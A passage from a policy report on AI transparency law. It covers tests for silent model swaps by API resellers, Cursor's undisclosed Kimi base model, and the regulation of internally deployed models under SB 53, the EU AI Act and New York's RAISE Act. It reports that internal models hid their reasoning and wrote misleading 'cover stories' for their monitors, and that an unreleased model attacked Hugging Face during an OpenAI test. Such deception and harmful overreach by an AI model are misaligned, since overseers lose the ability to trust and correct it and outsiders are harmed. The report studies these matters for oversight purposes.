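The API chose 7 less often, but two batches from the same model would also differ a little. To see how large a difference chance alone could produce, the tester mixes all 200 answers together, splits them at random into two groups of 100, records the difference in the number of 7s, and repeats this thousands of times. If the API and the reference copy behave the same way, the real difference of 18 should be typical of these random splits. But only about 1.4% of the splits produce a difference of 18 or more. Testers commonly treat anything under 5% as too unlikely to be chance, so this tester would conclude that the API and the reference copy behave differently.

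A provider that swaps only some requests is much harder to catch. Suppose the real model answers "7" 70% of the time and a cheaper model does so only 40% of the time. If the provider replaced the real model completely, a tester with about 40 answers from each side would detect the swap four times out of five. If the provider diverted one request in five, the rate would fall only to 64%, and the tester would need about 960 answers from each side for the same chance.

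The tester can also estimate how many requests the provider diverted. The API scored 52%, which is 18 points below the true model. Diverting every request would have lowered the score by 30 points, so the gap suggests that the cheaper model answered 60% of them. But with only 100 answers from each side, the data are consistent with any share from about 16% to 100%. The estimate also assumes that the tester has correctly guessed which cheaper model the provider used.

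*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies the same idea to whole replies. Its main test compares texts character by character. It adds the average similarity among the API's replies to the average similarity among the reference replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If one model wrote everything, the result should be close to zero. With about ten replies per prompt, the test detected typical alterations, such as quantization, 77% of the time. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would flag one or two of 31 faithful services by chance, so most of the eleven differences were probably real.

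A real difference shows only that customers are getting something other than the published model. It doesn't prove cheating, because the service may have quantized the model or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. The service may also have a bug or use different settings from the reference copy.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways a dishonest provider can evade testing. The provider can substitute another model on a random fraction of requests, or recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. It can also withhold technical details such as the probability the model assigned to each word. Those probabilities reveal far more than the text alone, but many APIs don't supply them. The study found that tests based only on text were unreliable against subtle or adaptive substitution. It also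 discussed using hardware that certifies which model it is running, which would require the provider's cooperation.

More recent work has concentrated on resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. It compares three of them with the official versions on four sets of questions. One service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the real models on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the samples collected. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) tries to make such audits cheap enough for ordinary customers. It covers 16 models from 10 families and the difficult case of mixed routing, where the auditor estimates what share of requests the reseller diverted.

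All these methods need a trustworthy reference, which limits their use for checking the largest developers. Anyone can download an open model to use as the reference. With a closed model, the official API is the only reference, so a customer can use it to check a reseller but not the developer. To detect a change by the developer, the customer must have saved replies from before the change. Even then, the comparison shows that something changed, but not whether it was the weights, the classifiers or the hidden instructions.

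### What the law requires after a silent change

If Larkfield started serving a new frontier model, Heron 3, under the name "heron-2" without announcing it, SB 53 would require a transparency report on Heron 3 when Larkfield made the switch. Sending some requests to an older model that already has a report would not require a new one. A quantized copy of Heron 2, or a new set of hidden instructions for it, would need a report only if the change made Heron 2 a "substantially modified version", which depends first on the criteria Larkfield wrote.

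A reseller that swaps models usually owes no report, because SB 53 regulates the companies that train frontier models. In the EU, a German software firm that builds on Heron 2 should eventually learn of a major change from Larkfield's updated documents, but the firm's customers and the public may not.

Consumer-protection law is more useful here than the AI statutes. A company that charges for one model and supplies another has made a false statement about the product, regardless of how much compute was used to train either model. Business customers can also sue for breach of contract. A case is harder to win when the terms of service let the provider change its models at any time, or when the customer chose a name that promised only the newest version. A statistical test can show that the answers differ, but a regulator would probably need server records to show that the provider switched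 models on purpose.

### Products that don't name their model

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released Composer 2 in March 2026 and presented it as its own model. The launch post didn't mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2, and its price per input token was a tenth of Opus's, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*.

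A developer who posts as Fynn found an internal identifier referring to Kimi in Cursor's API responses, according to the aggregator Particle.news. After users pressed Cursor for an explanation, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported his statement that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the use as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, acknowledged the omission. Cursor now names Kimi K2.5 as the base of both Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5.

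The reports were therefore correct, and nobody has shown that Cursor used the model without permission. Robinson's figure comes from Cursor itself and is weak evidence of how much of Composer 2's ability came from each company, because a base model supplies most of the general knowledge and command of language that later training builds on.

SB 53 would not have exposed the connection. The Act counts the compute used to train a preceding model, so Cursor would have had to add Moonshot's training compute to its own. Moonshot has reported 32 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2.5, or roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. If that is a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the Act's threshold. Even above the threshold, a developer could keep its base model secret, because the transparency report has no entry for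 it.

The EU rules go further. The Commission normally treats a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to Robinson, Cursor's own training used about three times the original compute. If Cursor offered Composer 2 to European customers, it probably had to publish a summary of the training data it had added. The Commission's template for that summary includes the name of any model that the new one modifies, so a compliant summary would have named Kimi on the day of the launch. The estimated total compute is also above the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but the estimate is too rough to establish whether Cursor also had the duties that apply to such models.

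Most products with an unnamed supplier are simpler than Composer 2. A company rents a model through an API, adds its own screens and instructions, and sells the result as its own assistant. The company has not trained or altered a model, so neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for model providers require it to tell the public whose model it uses. The supplier may have to publish a transparency report on the model, but the report doesn't have to list the products that use the model.

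Consumer law forbids false statements, and it also forbids omitting some facts that would matter to a reasonable buyer. Some buyers care who made the underlying model; a defence contractor, for instance, may have a rule against Chinese models. In Cursor's favour, an American company hosted Kimi K2.5, so customers' code did not have to go to China. A company that has done three-quarters of the training also has some basis for calling the result its own. A regulator would have an easier case against a company that denied using the model when a customer asked.

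Licences can require disclosure where statutes don't. Moonshot's public licence for the Kimi K2 family requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Cursor's arrangement through Fireworks may have had different terms, which the companies haven't published. For most business customers, the practical protection is a clause in the purchase contract that requires the seller to name the base model and give notice before changing it.

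## Use inside the company that built the model

A company can restrict a model to its own staff and use it for months to write code, test other models or prepare training data. The public will hear of this only if the company or someone inside it says so. Outsiders can't send the model questions and compare its answers with those of other models, as thousands of people can with an anonymous model on OpenRouter.

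### Two definitions

Researchers disagree about which models count as internal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Under this definition, a model no longer counts once the company starts selling it, even if employees keep using it exactly as before. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, but adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which distinguishes internal deployment from development.

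*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) objects that this leaves out many of the models that matter. A company may sell a model and also have it write the code that trains its successor. A serious error in that code does the same damage whether or not customers can buy the model. The paper therefore defines an internally deployed model as one whose work includes "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as AI research, producing training data, testing models and maintaining core systems. It calls a model that only its developer can use an "unreleased model" and treats such models as a related but separate subject.

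The two definitions overlap only in part. Stix and colleagues' definition counts an unreleased model that only summarises staff meeting minutes as internal, but not a model on general sale that also generates training data. Charnock and colleagues' definition classifies both models the opposite way.

California's SB 53 covers more than either definition. It refers to a developer's "internal use of its frontier models" without requiring that the model be unreleased or the task important. A large developer's risk assessments should therefore cover how its own staff use models that it also sells.

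The definition based on tasks is more useful when the concern is accidents. Unreleased models matter most for secrecy, because outsiders can at least test a model that is on sale. But outsiders may learn little from those tests about the copy that employees use. As Kwon and Casper explain, companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Employees may also be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, or let it change the company's code or start training runs.

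### How the public has found out

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees used it for weeks before its announcement, and the company later disclosed a good deal about that use. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model for signs of misbehaviour before opening it to staff generally, and estimated that it made employees four times as productive on average. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't mean that Anthropic's research went four times as fast, since experiments also need chips and time to run.

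In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer deploys a model, so OpenAI could have paused that use without telling the public.

Companies also reveal unreleased models by publishing what the models produce. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, gives two examples from mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model behind it, so these results are good evidence of the models' abilities if the proofs are correct. They are not evidence of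 what safeguards the models have or what else employees use them for.

The same report, published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they sold, and that many employees no longer believed those models could be released safely. In internal tests, the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some people in the companies and the wider research community wanted to keep future frontier models in-house. Others questioned whether the companies should train new ones at all.

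Spokespeople for Anthropic and OpenAI did not dispute in their replies that the stronger models exist. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back models even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Mills's report relies on anonymous sources and does not name the models or give test scores, so readers can't judge how large the gap is. The most worried employees may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the account is consistent with OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision the company explained publicly.

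Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would start to keep their best models to themselves for competitive reasons. The first company to automate its own AI research could keep widening its lead and would have little reason to sell its competitors the means to catch up. In the debates that Mills describes, the reason is safety. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason a company was acting on, since both lead it to keep the model private.

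### What California requires

SB 53 regulates internal use mainly through the safety framework that a large frontier developer must publish and the summaries it must send to Cal OES. The framework has to cover catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, so anyone can read how a company plans to handle internal models. However, the framework doesn't have to identify which models the company has. A report of a critical safety incident must also indicate whether the incident was associated with internal use.

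In the text that AGORA reproduces, the summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act doesn't specify how often a developer must assess this risk. That depends on the developer's own framework, which the developer must follow. If Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, had promised one assessment a year, it could argue that it had nothing to summarise in the other three quarters.

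Larkfield could also replace the three-month interval with a longer one. The new schedule must be "reasonable", and Larkfield must tell Cal OES about it in writing, but the Act has no procedure for Cal OES to reject it. The Act also does not specify what a summary must contain, so a very short and vague summary might comply if it made no materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

Few people will read the summaries of internal-use assessments, because they are exempt from California's public records law and Cal OES must limit them to staff with a specific need to know. The Act treats them as more private than incident reports. Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. The annual report that Cal OES must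 produce covers only incidents. A state legislator might therefore have no way to find out how many companies had found serious risks in their internal models.

*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) describes a version of the bill that required a large developer to publish on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to state in its safety protocol how often, in days, it would do so. By September the bill required only confidential summaries. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this change among those that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

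The Act gives a different reason for the secrecy, which is that the assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is probably true of some details, but the July version already let developers redact their internal-use reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The public would still have learned from a heavily redacted report that the company had assessed an internal model and when, so security alone doesn't explain why the Legislature gave up that disclosure.

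### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act largely copies California's rules. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must send a new state office quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The consultancy ML Strategies reads the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally, and takes this as a sign that lawmakers wanted to regulate how companies develop models as well as what they sell.

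The state's Department of Financial Services could probably specify what a useful summary contains, using a rulemaking power that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. Cal OES can't do this for California's summaries.

European law has no equivalent of the quarterly summary, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research argues that it does, and Kwon and Casper largely adopt his argument. On this view, a company that gives its employees a working AI tool has put a system into service, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use. The exemption for research, testing and development would not apply, because on this reading it covers only work done before a system goes into service.

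Article 2(6) also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, such as a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. A tool that speeds up work on the company's next commercial model would not qualify, because the research serves a product.

These arguments work better for systems than for models, and the EU's Code of Practice covers models. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, under which a model can count as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. However, they don't discuss the recital's exemption for purely internal processes, which is the main obstacle to their conclusion.

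Even if the Act applies, the AI Office will learn much less about an unreleased model than about one on sale. Companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter must send a detailed Model Report only when they place a model on the market. Charnock and colleagues point out that this report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so officials may learn about some internal use afterwards. Until then, officials have the company's general safety framework and its reports of any serious incidents, which signatories must submit at every stage of a model's life.

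### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper examined the American and European rules as of January 2026 and found three gaps: the rules' scope is unclear, assessments are fixed at one point in time, and regulators can't see which models exist.

Under the California and New York Acts, a developer's framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither Act defines "extensively", so the scope of the requirement is unclear. The word could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours they use it, or how far the company depends on the results.

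The word is vague, but it affects less of SB 53 than Kwon and Casper suggest. It appears only in the clause about that review and doesn't limit the duties to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries. A developer could use the vagueness to postpone its review, but not to avoid reporting.

The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell is not a large frontier developer, because SB 53 counts revenue, not spending. It therefore does not have to send summaries to Cal OES or publish a framework. If it never lets an outsider use its model, it does not have to publish a transparency report either. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act's civil penalties would not apply to it.

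The second gap arises because internal models can change constantly. A company has to keep each released version stable so that customers' software keeps working, but its engineers can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several specialised versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, yet the developer may have judged each change too small to disclose.

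SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a report when it modifies a model that it uses only in-house, however large it considers the change. The developer's criteria for a substantial modification determine only when it owes a new transparency report, and it owes one only when it deploys the model. Cal OES might learn of the change from the developer's next summary, provided that the developer had reassessed the model by then.

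The EU's Code covers changes to a model better, at least as written. It requires evaluations throughout a model's life, including when the developer gives the model more tools or more computing power for each task. But the developer decides whether a change is material enough to require an update to its Model Report, so small changes can add up without one.

Suppose Larkfield considers a rise of five points on a hacking test to be material, and its unreleased model, Heron 3, gains three points a month. If Larkfield compares each version with the previous month's, it will never find a material change, even though the model gains 18 points in six months. If it compares each version with the last one it reported, it will have to report again in the second month. A regulator could prevent much of this underreporting by requiring the second method.

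The third gap is the hardest to close. When a model is on sale, officials can learn about it from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and press reports, regardless of what the developer discloses. They have none of these sources for an internal model. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, because a regulator needs to know that a model exists before it can ask for documents about it, but needs those documents to learn that the model exists.

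They think the problem is worst in a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and even weights from developers of advanced AI. But the department would have to know whom to ask, and the bill's main sanction, a ban on releasing a model without complying, would not affect a company that never released its model.

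California has no register of developers, and the one New York will have won't require companies to list their models. Both states will receive summaries without the test results behind them, and Kwon and Casper find that neither law provides an independent means of verification. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

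Few companies can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of them are famous, so the authorities already know who they are and mainly lack knowledge of their models. The EU's duty to notify the Commission of very large models, which Kwon and Casper don't discuss, would also reveal an internal model if it applied, but it seems to cover only models that developers intend to place on the EU market.

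Kwon and Casper describe several possible remedies without recommending one. A law could, for example, require a company to report a model once running it in-house has used a set amount of computing power. This threshold would be hard to evade, but it would be a crude measure of risk. A model that sorts millions of support messages might reach it long before one that occasionally rewrites the company's training code.

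### What developers could report

No law specifies what a report on internal use should contain, so Charnock and colleagues have drawn up a list of questions in four categories.

| Category | What the developer would report | Main objection to publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to those on sale; scores on tests of programming and AI research; the share of in-house computing it uses | Competitors could learn about new models and research plans |
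| Usage | The kinds of task it does; how long it works without human direction; how much of its work experts review | It could reveal the company's methods or attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the model; whether anyone has tried to make the model fool the monitors | Attackers, or the model itself, could use the details to avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company reviews its practices | It could expose weak procedures |

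For companies unwilling to answer everything, the paper picks out four questions. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them? How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models? What safeguards are in place? What proportion of changes to the system that trains frontier models does a human expert review, and how? The last answer is especially useful because it includes a number readers could follow over time. If the proportion fell from 90% to 30% in a year, they would learn something important about the company without seeing its code.

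Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal use every 90 days, or sooner if it changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a chapter in a system card, because companies publish system cards when they release models, and much internal use is unconnected to any release.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a way to decide when a change is significant. Its April 2026 report, written by Oscar Delaney and colleagues and summarised by Charnock and colleagues, starts from a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a use of AI is safe enough. A developer would publish a safety case for its internal use and update it whenever something invalidated the argument, such as a new opportunity for the model to get around its monitors. The more capability or risk had increased since the last version,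 the more detailed the update would be. After a quarter with little change, the developer could mostly confirm that the old argument still held.

This would spare companies a lot of repetitive paperwork. The developer would still decide whether its own argument had failed, which is also the weakness of the EU's Code. But an investigator could later compare the published argument with the company's records and judge whether the developer should have noticed the failure earlier. Charnock and colleagues would also require reports on new privileged tasks even when the existing safety case covered them, so that important uses were recorded.

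A report's value depends on its author's honesty, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. They nevertheless think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because SB 53 makes them publish frameworks that regulators could later hold against them. This argument is not very convincing, because a framework describes procedures, and hardly anyone outside the company could tell whether a report on an unreleased model was true. A company with embarrassing test results would also have an obvious reason to play them down.

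Direct access provides better evidence. In May 2026 METR published a risk report based on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues describe it as the first assessment of its kind across several companies. Earlier, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to allow either kind of examination.

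### Publication and secrecy

The most far-reaching argument for publication is based on a worry raised by Stix and colleagues, that a company could use unreleased models to speed up its own research so much that it gained enormous economic and political influence before anyone else noticed. This forecast depends on internal models pulling far ahead of those on sale. If it is right, confidential reports to a government office are only a partial remedy, because the officials who receive them could share in the power or keep quiet about it. Stix and colleagues recommend sharing information with selected government agencies and cleared staff, but their worry supports publishing it more widely.

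Kwon and Casper similarly argue that when a company uses its best model to build the next one, its internal decisions determine what the public will be able to buy, and how soon. If lawmakers do not learn that research has sped up until the next product appears, they will have less time to prepare.

The most concrete argument comes from accidents that have already happened. Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to sensitive systems. According to Mills, unreleased models caused several of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face was not a customer in that OpenAI test and had not agreed to take the risk.

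The risk of theft is the strongest argument for keeping an unreleased model secret, because the model may be the most valuable thing a company owns and announcing it shows thieves what to look for. But foreign intelligence services can guess that the leading developers have better models than the ones they sell, and a description of the company's security would help them far more than confirmation that the model exists. Kwon and Casper use the danger of theft to argue for more oversight, because competition discourages companies from paying for slow and expensive protections, such as computers with no internet connection.

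Companies also have a commercial interest in keeping their plans from competitors. News of a large training run months before the product is ready would help other developers plan their own releases. Delaying publication would solve much of this problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company first tell auditors and regulators how its internal models relate to its public ones, and publish the information a little later.

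They also warn that if one developer reported suddenly moving much of its computing power to internal AI research, its competitors might race to do the same, with less attention to safety. They would therefore give any computing figures that might have this effect to regulators or evaluators and keep them out of public reports. But secrecy could also encourage racing, because companies that can't see what their competitors have may assume the worst. There is little evidence about which effect is stronger.

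Most of these objections are good reasons to withhold details, such as the design of a monitoring system or exactly how a company divides its chips. They are much weaker reasons to hide that an unreleased model exists, roughly how far it surpasses the models on sale, what kinds of work it does, and whether people check that work. Charnock and colleagues reach a similar compromise, with general reports for the public and fuller ones for regulators and trusted evaluators.

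### Whistleblowers

When a company doesn't report a dangerous internal model, its employees may be the only people who can. SB 53 protects some of them. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also may not use a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent such a report.

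SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. These protections apply at frontier developers of every size, including a laboratory with large investments and no revenue, which does not have to send summaries of its risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services.

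The Act also makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. An employee need only show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. If the employee wins, a court can make the developer pay their legal fees.

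Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

The main limit is that covered employees include only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works with an unreleased model all day may know more about its behaviour than the safety team, but is not covered unless the job includes one of those responsibilities. California's general whistleblower law still protects engineers who report a violation of the law, but it offers less protection to those who report a danger that involves no violation.

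The July 2025 version of the bill, which Bennett analysed, would have protected contractors and stopped developers from silencing outside firms that helped them assess catastrophic risk. The September version removed contractors from the protections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 53 protects employees who report to officials or to people inside the company, but not those who go to a journalist. The protected reports are exempt from the public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report on them containing only anonymised and combined information. The employees who spoke to Axios in November therefore could not rely on SB 53, although they told the public more about unreleased models than any report under the Act has.

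In New York, an employee who wanted to report an internal model would have to rely on the state's general employment law. Kwon and Casper find no whistleblower provisions in the RAISE Act, and none of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's text of the amended Act mentions any.

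## Private use by customers

A customer that buys access to a model previously used only by the developer's own staff may want to hide that the model exists, that the customer has access to it, or what the customer does with it. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act put most of their disclosure duties on developers, so the required disclosures can reveal that a model exists but rarely identify a customer or reveal how that customer uses the model.

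| Secret | Rules that can make it public | Who may learn it in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | SB 53's transparency report; the EU's training-data summary | The EU's AI Office, sometimes before release |
| A particular customer has it | Procurement records; securities law, if the contract is important enough | The provider and any cloud company in between |
| What the customer does with it | Notices that people are dealing with AI; securities law in some cases | The provider, through its logs; courts and police with legal authority |

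A law firm that drafts contracts with a model anyone can buy may be happy to advertise that it uses the model, but it must protect its clients' documents. A company that has bought a model its competitors can't buy may want to keep secret both the documents it gives the model and the fact that it uses the model at all.

### A model with one customer

Suppose Larkfield, the invented Californian developer with revenue of $2 billion, finishes Heron 3 in 2027 and sells a year of sole access to an invented San Francisco investment firm called Tarnbrook Capital. Tarnbrook pays $150 million to use the model through an API and will use it to choose investments. Both companies promise to keep the deal and the model secret. They sign on 1 September, and Tarnbrook's access begins on 1 October.

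Heron 3 is a frontier model under SB 53 because its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. Larkfield deploys it on 1 October, when Tarnbrook can first use it, not in September, when the contract is signed. Giving Tarnbrook access counts as deployment even though the arrangement is secret and exclusive.

Larkfield would have a weak claim to the exclusion for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, even if its lawyers called Tarnbrook an "evaluation partner" and required monthly feedback. Tarnbrook is paying $150 million and investing real money on the model's advice, so the feedback is a side benefit. The exclusion would better fit a two-week trial in which Tarnbrook only tested the model on old market data before deciding whether to buy. It might also cover a period in which the two companies fine-tuned the model together, but probably not once Tarnbrook began trading on the results.

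Larkfield must therefore publish a transparency report on its website by 1 October. The report must state the model's intended uses. Larkfield has sold the model only for investment analysis, so omitting that use would be hard to defend, although including it could let readers guess the customer's industry. The report must also include restrictions that apply generally. Terms negotiated with a single customer normally do not count as general restrictions, but Heron 3 has only one customer, so every term applies to everyone who can use it. It is safer to disclose that the model is not on general sale.

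Larkfield does not have to name Tarnbrook. None of the eleven items in the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, concerns customers or how many there are. Leaving the name out is therefore not a redaction that Larkfield would have to justify.

The risk summaries would give other investors little of the information they most want. In Counsel Stack's text, the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that commits theft "by false pretense" without meaningful human oversight and causes more than $1 billion in losses in a single incident. An unsupervised trading agent that defrauded other investors might qualify, but a fund that lawfully used Heron 3 to outperform them would not, regardless of the size of their losses.

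The confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse Larkfield from publishing. A contract overrides SB 53 only when the two strictly conflict and the other party is a federal government entity. Commercial contracts usually provide for legally required disclosures. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, let either side disclose confidential information when the law requires it, normally after notifying the other. Even if Larkfield's contract had no such clause, a court would be unlikely to enforce a promise to break a statute.

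Larkfield might still be tempted to say nothing. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is less than three days of Tarnbrook's fees. The Attorney General would also have to learn about the deal before seeking a penalty, and SB 53's whistleblower rules protect some of Larkfield's safety staff but nobody at Tarnbrook.

### The same sale in Europe

If Tarnbrook were in Frankfurt, Larkfield would place Heron 3 on the EU market on 1 October. Larkfield would have to publish a summary of the training data by then, so the model's existence would become public in Europe as well. The AI Office should already know about Heron 3 from Larkfield's notification, and would also receive a Model Report if Larkfield had signed the Code of Practice's safety chapter.

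None of these documents has to name Tarnbrook publicly, though the Commission could probably obtain the name if it needed it for an investigation. If Tarnbrook built Heron 3 into its own trading system, the European rules would entitle it to technical documentation that a Californian customer would have to negotiate for.

If Tarnbrook used the model only in San Francisco, Larkfield would not have placed it on the EU market. That could change if Tarnbrook analysts at a Frankfurt branch started using it. It could also change if Tarnbrook built the model into an investment app and sold the app in Europe, unless Larkfield had clearly ruled out use in the EU.

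The case is less certain if Tarnbrook sends finished research to a client in Frankfurt. The AI Act covers some foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, so Tarnbrook might have duties of its own. But the client would receive a document, not access to Heron 3, so Larkfield would have a good argument that it had not placed the model on the EU market.

### Changing one fact at a time

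If training had taken 8 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not require a report on Heron 3, however capable it was. California's separate law on training data would not apply either, because Larkfield isn't offering the model to the public. The companies could keep the model's existence secret. EU law would treat the Frankfurt sale differently, because 8 × 10^25 is eight times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

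Suppose instead that the buyer is a US federal agency. The agency is a third party in the ordinary sense, so Larkfield has deployed the model, but a secrecy clause in the contract could strictly conflict with SB 53 and remove the duty to publish. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so Larkfield's assessments could leave out risks from the agency's lawful operations. Neither exception applies when the buyer is a Californian city or a foreign government. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does not expressly exempt the models inside them.

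If Larkfield owned Tarnbrook, it would probably still owe a report in California, for the same reason as the developer whose sister company was a retailer. If Larkfield instead closed the subsidiary and ran a trading desk with its own employees, the trading would be internal use, and Larkfield would owe no public report on the model. In the EU, investing for clients is a service to third parties, so a model essential to it would probably count as placed on the market. The exemption for purely internal processes would be easier to claim if the desk invested only Larkfield's own money.

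SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue towards its threshold, so an owner's revenue can push a laboratory over it. If an investment group with $600 million in yearly revenue bought a laboratory and trained a frontier model for its own trading, the laboratory would become a large frontier developer the following year. It would have to publish a safety framework even if no outsider ever used the model.

Larkfield could also sell Tarnbrook the model's answers without giving Tarnbrook access to the model. If Larkfield's staff ran Heron 3 each morning and sold Tarnbrook a list of forecasts, Tarnbrook would be like someone who buys a guidebook written by AI, and Larkfield would probably not have deployed the model. If the staff only typed in Tarnbrook's questions and sent back the replies, a court required to read the Act liberally could decide that Tarnbrook was using the model through an intermediary.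 In either case, selling forecasts to a customer in Frankfurt would probably bring the model under the EU's rules, because the model would be essential to the service.

### Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3

The best-known exclusive deal for a leading model was public from the start. On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it was "teaming up with OpenAI to exclusively license GPT-3", which it called the largest and most advanced language model in the world. OpenAI (2020) announced the licence the same day and said it covered Microsoft's "own products and services".

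InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) reported that OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-3 through its API, which had already received tens of thousands of applications, despite licensing the model exclusively to Microsoft. Microsoft's exclusive right was presumably to the model itself, which it could build into its products in ways that API customers could not. Tarnbrook's deal is stricter because nobody else can use Heron 3 at all.

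The announcements revealed the model, the buyer and the general purpose, but not the price or the exact rights. SB 53 would not have required even that much. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. That took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a three-hundredth of the Californian threshold. Microsoft had good commercial reasons to publicise the licence, since it wanted customers to buy products built on the model. An investment firm that profits from knowing something its competitors don't has an incentive to keep its licence secret.

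### What API contracts keep confidential

Few customers negotiate a contract like Tarnbrook's. Most accept the provider's standard terms, which do more to keep the content of their requests confidential than to conceal that they are customers.

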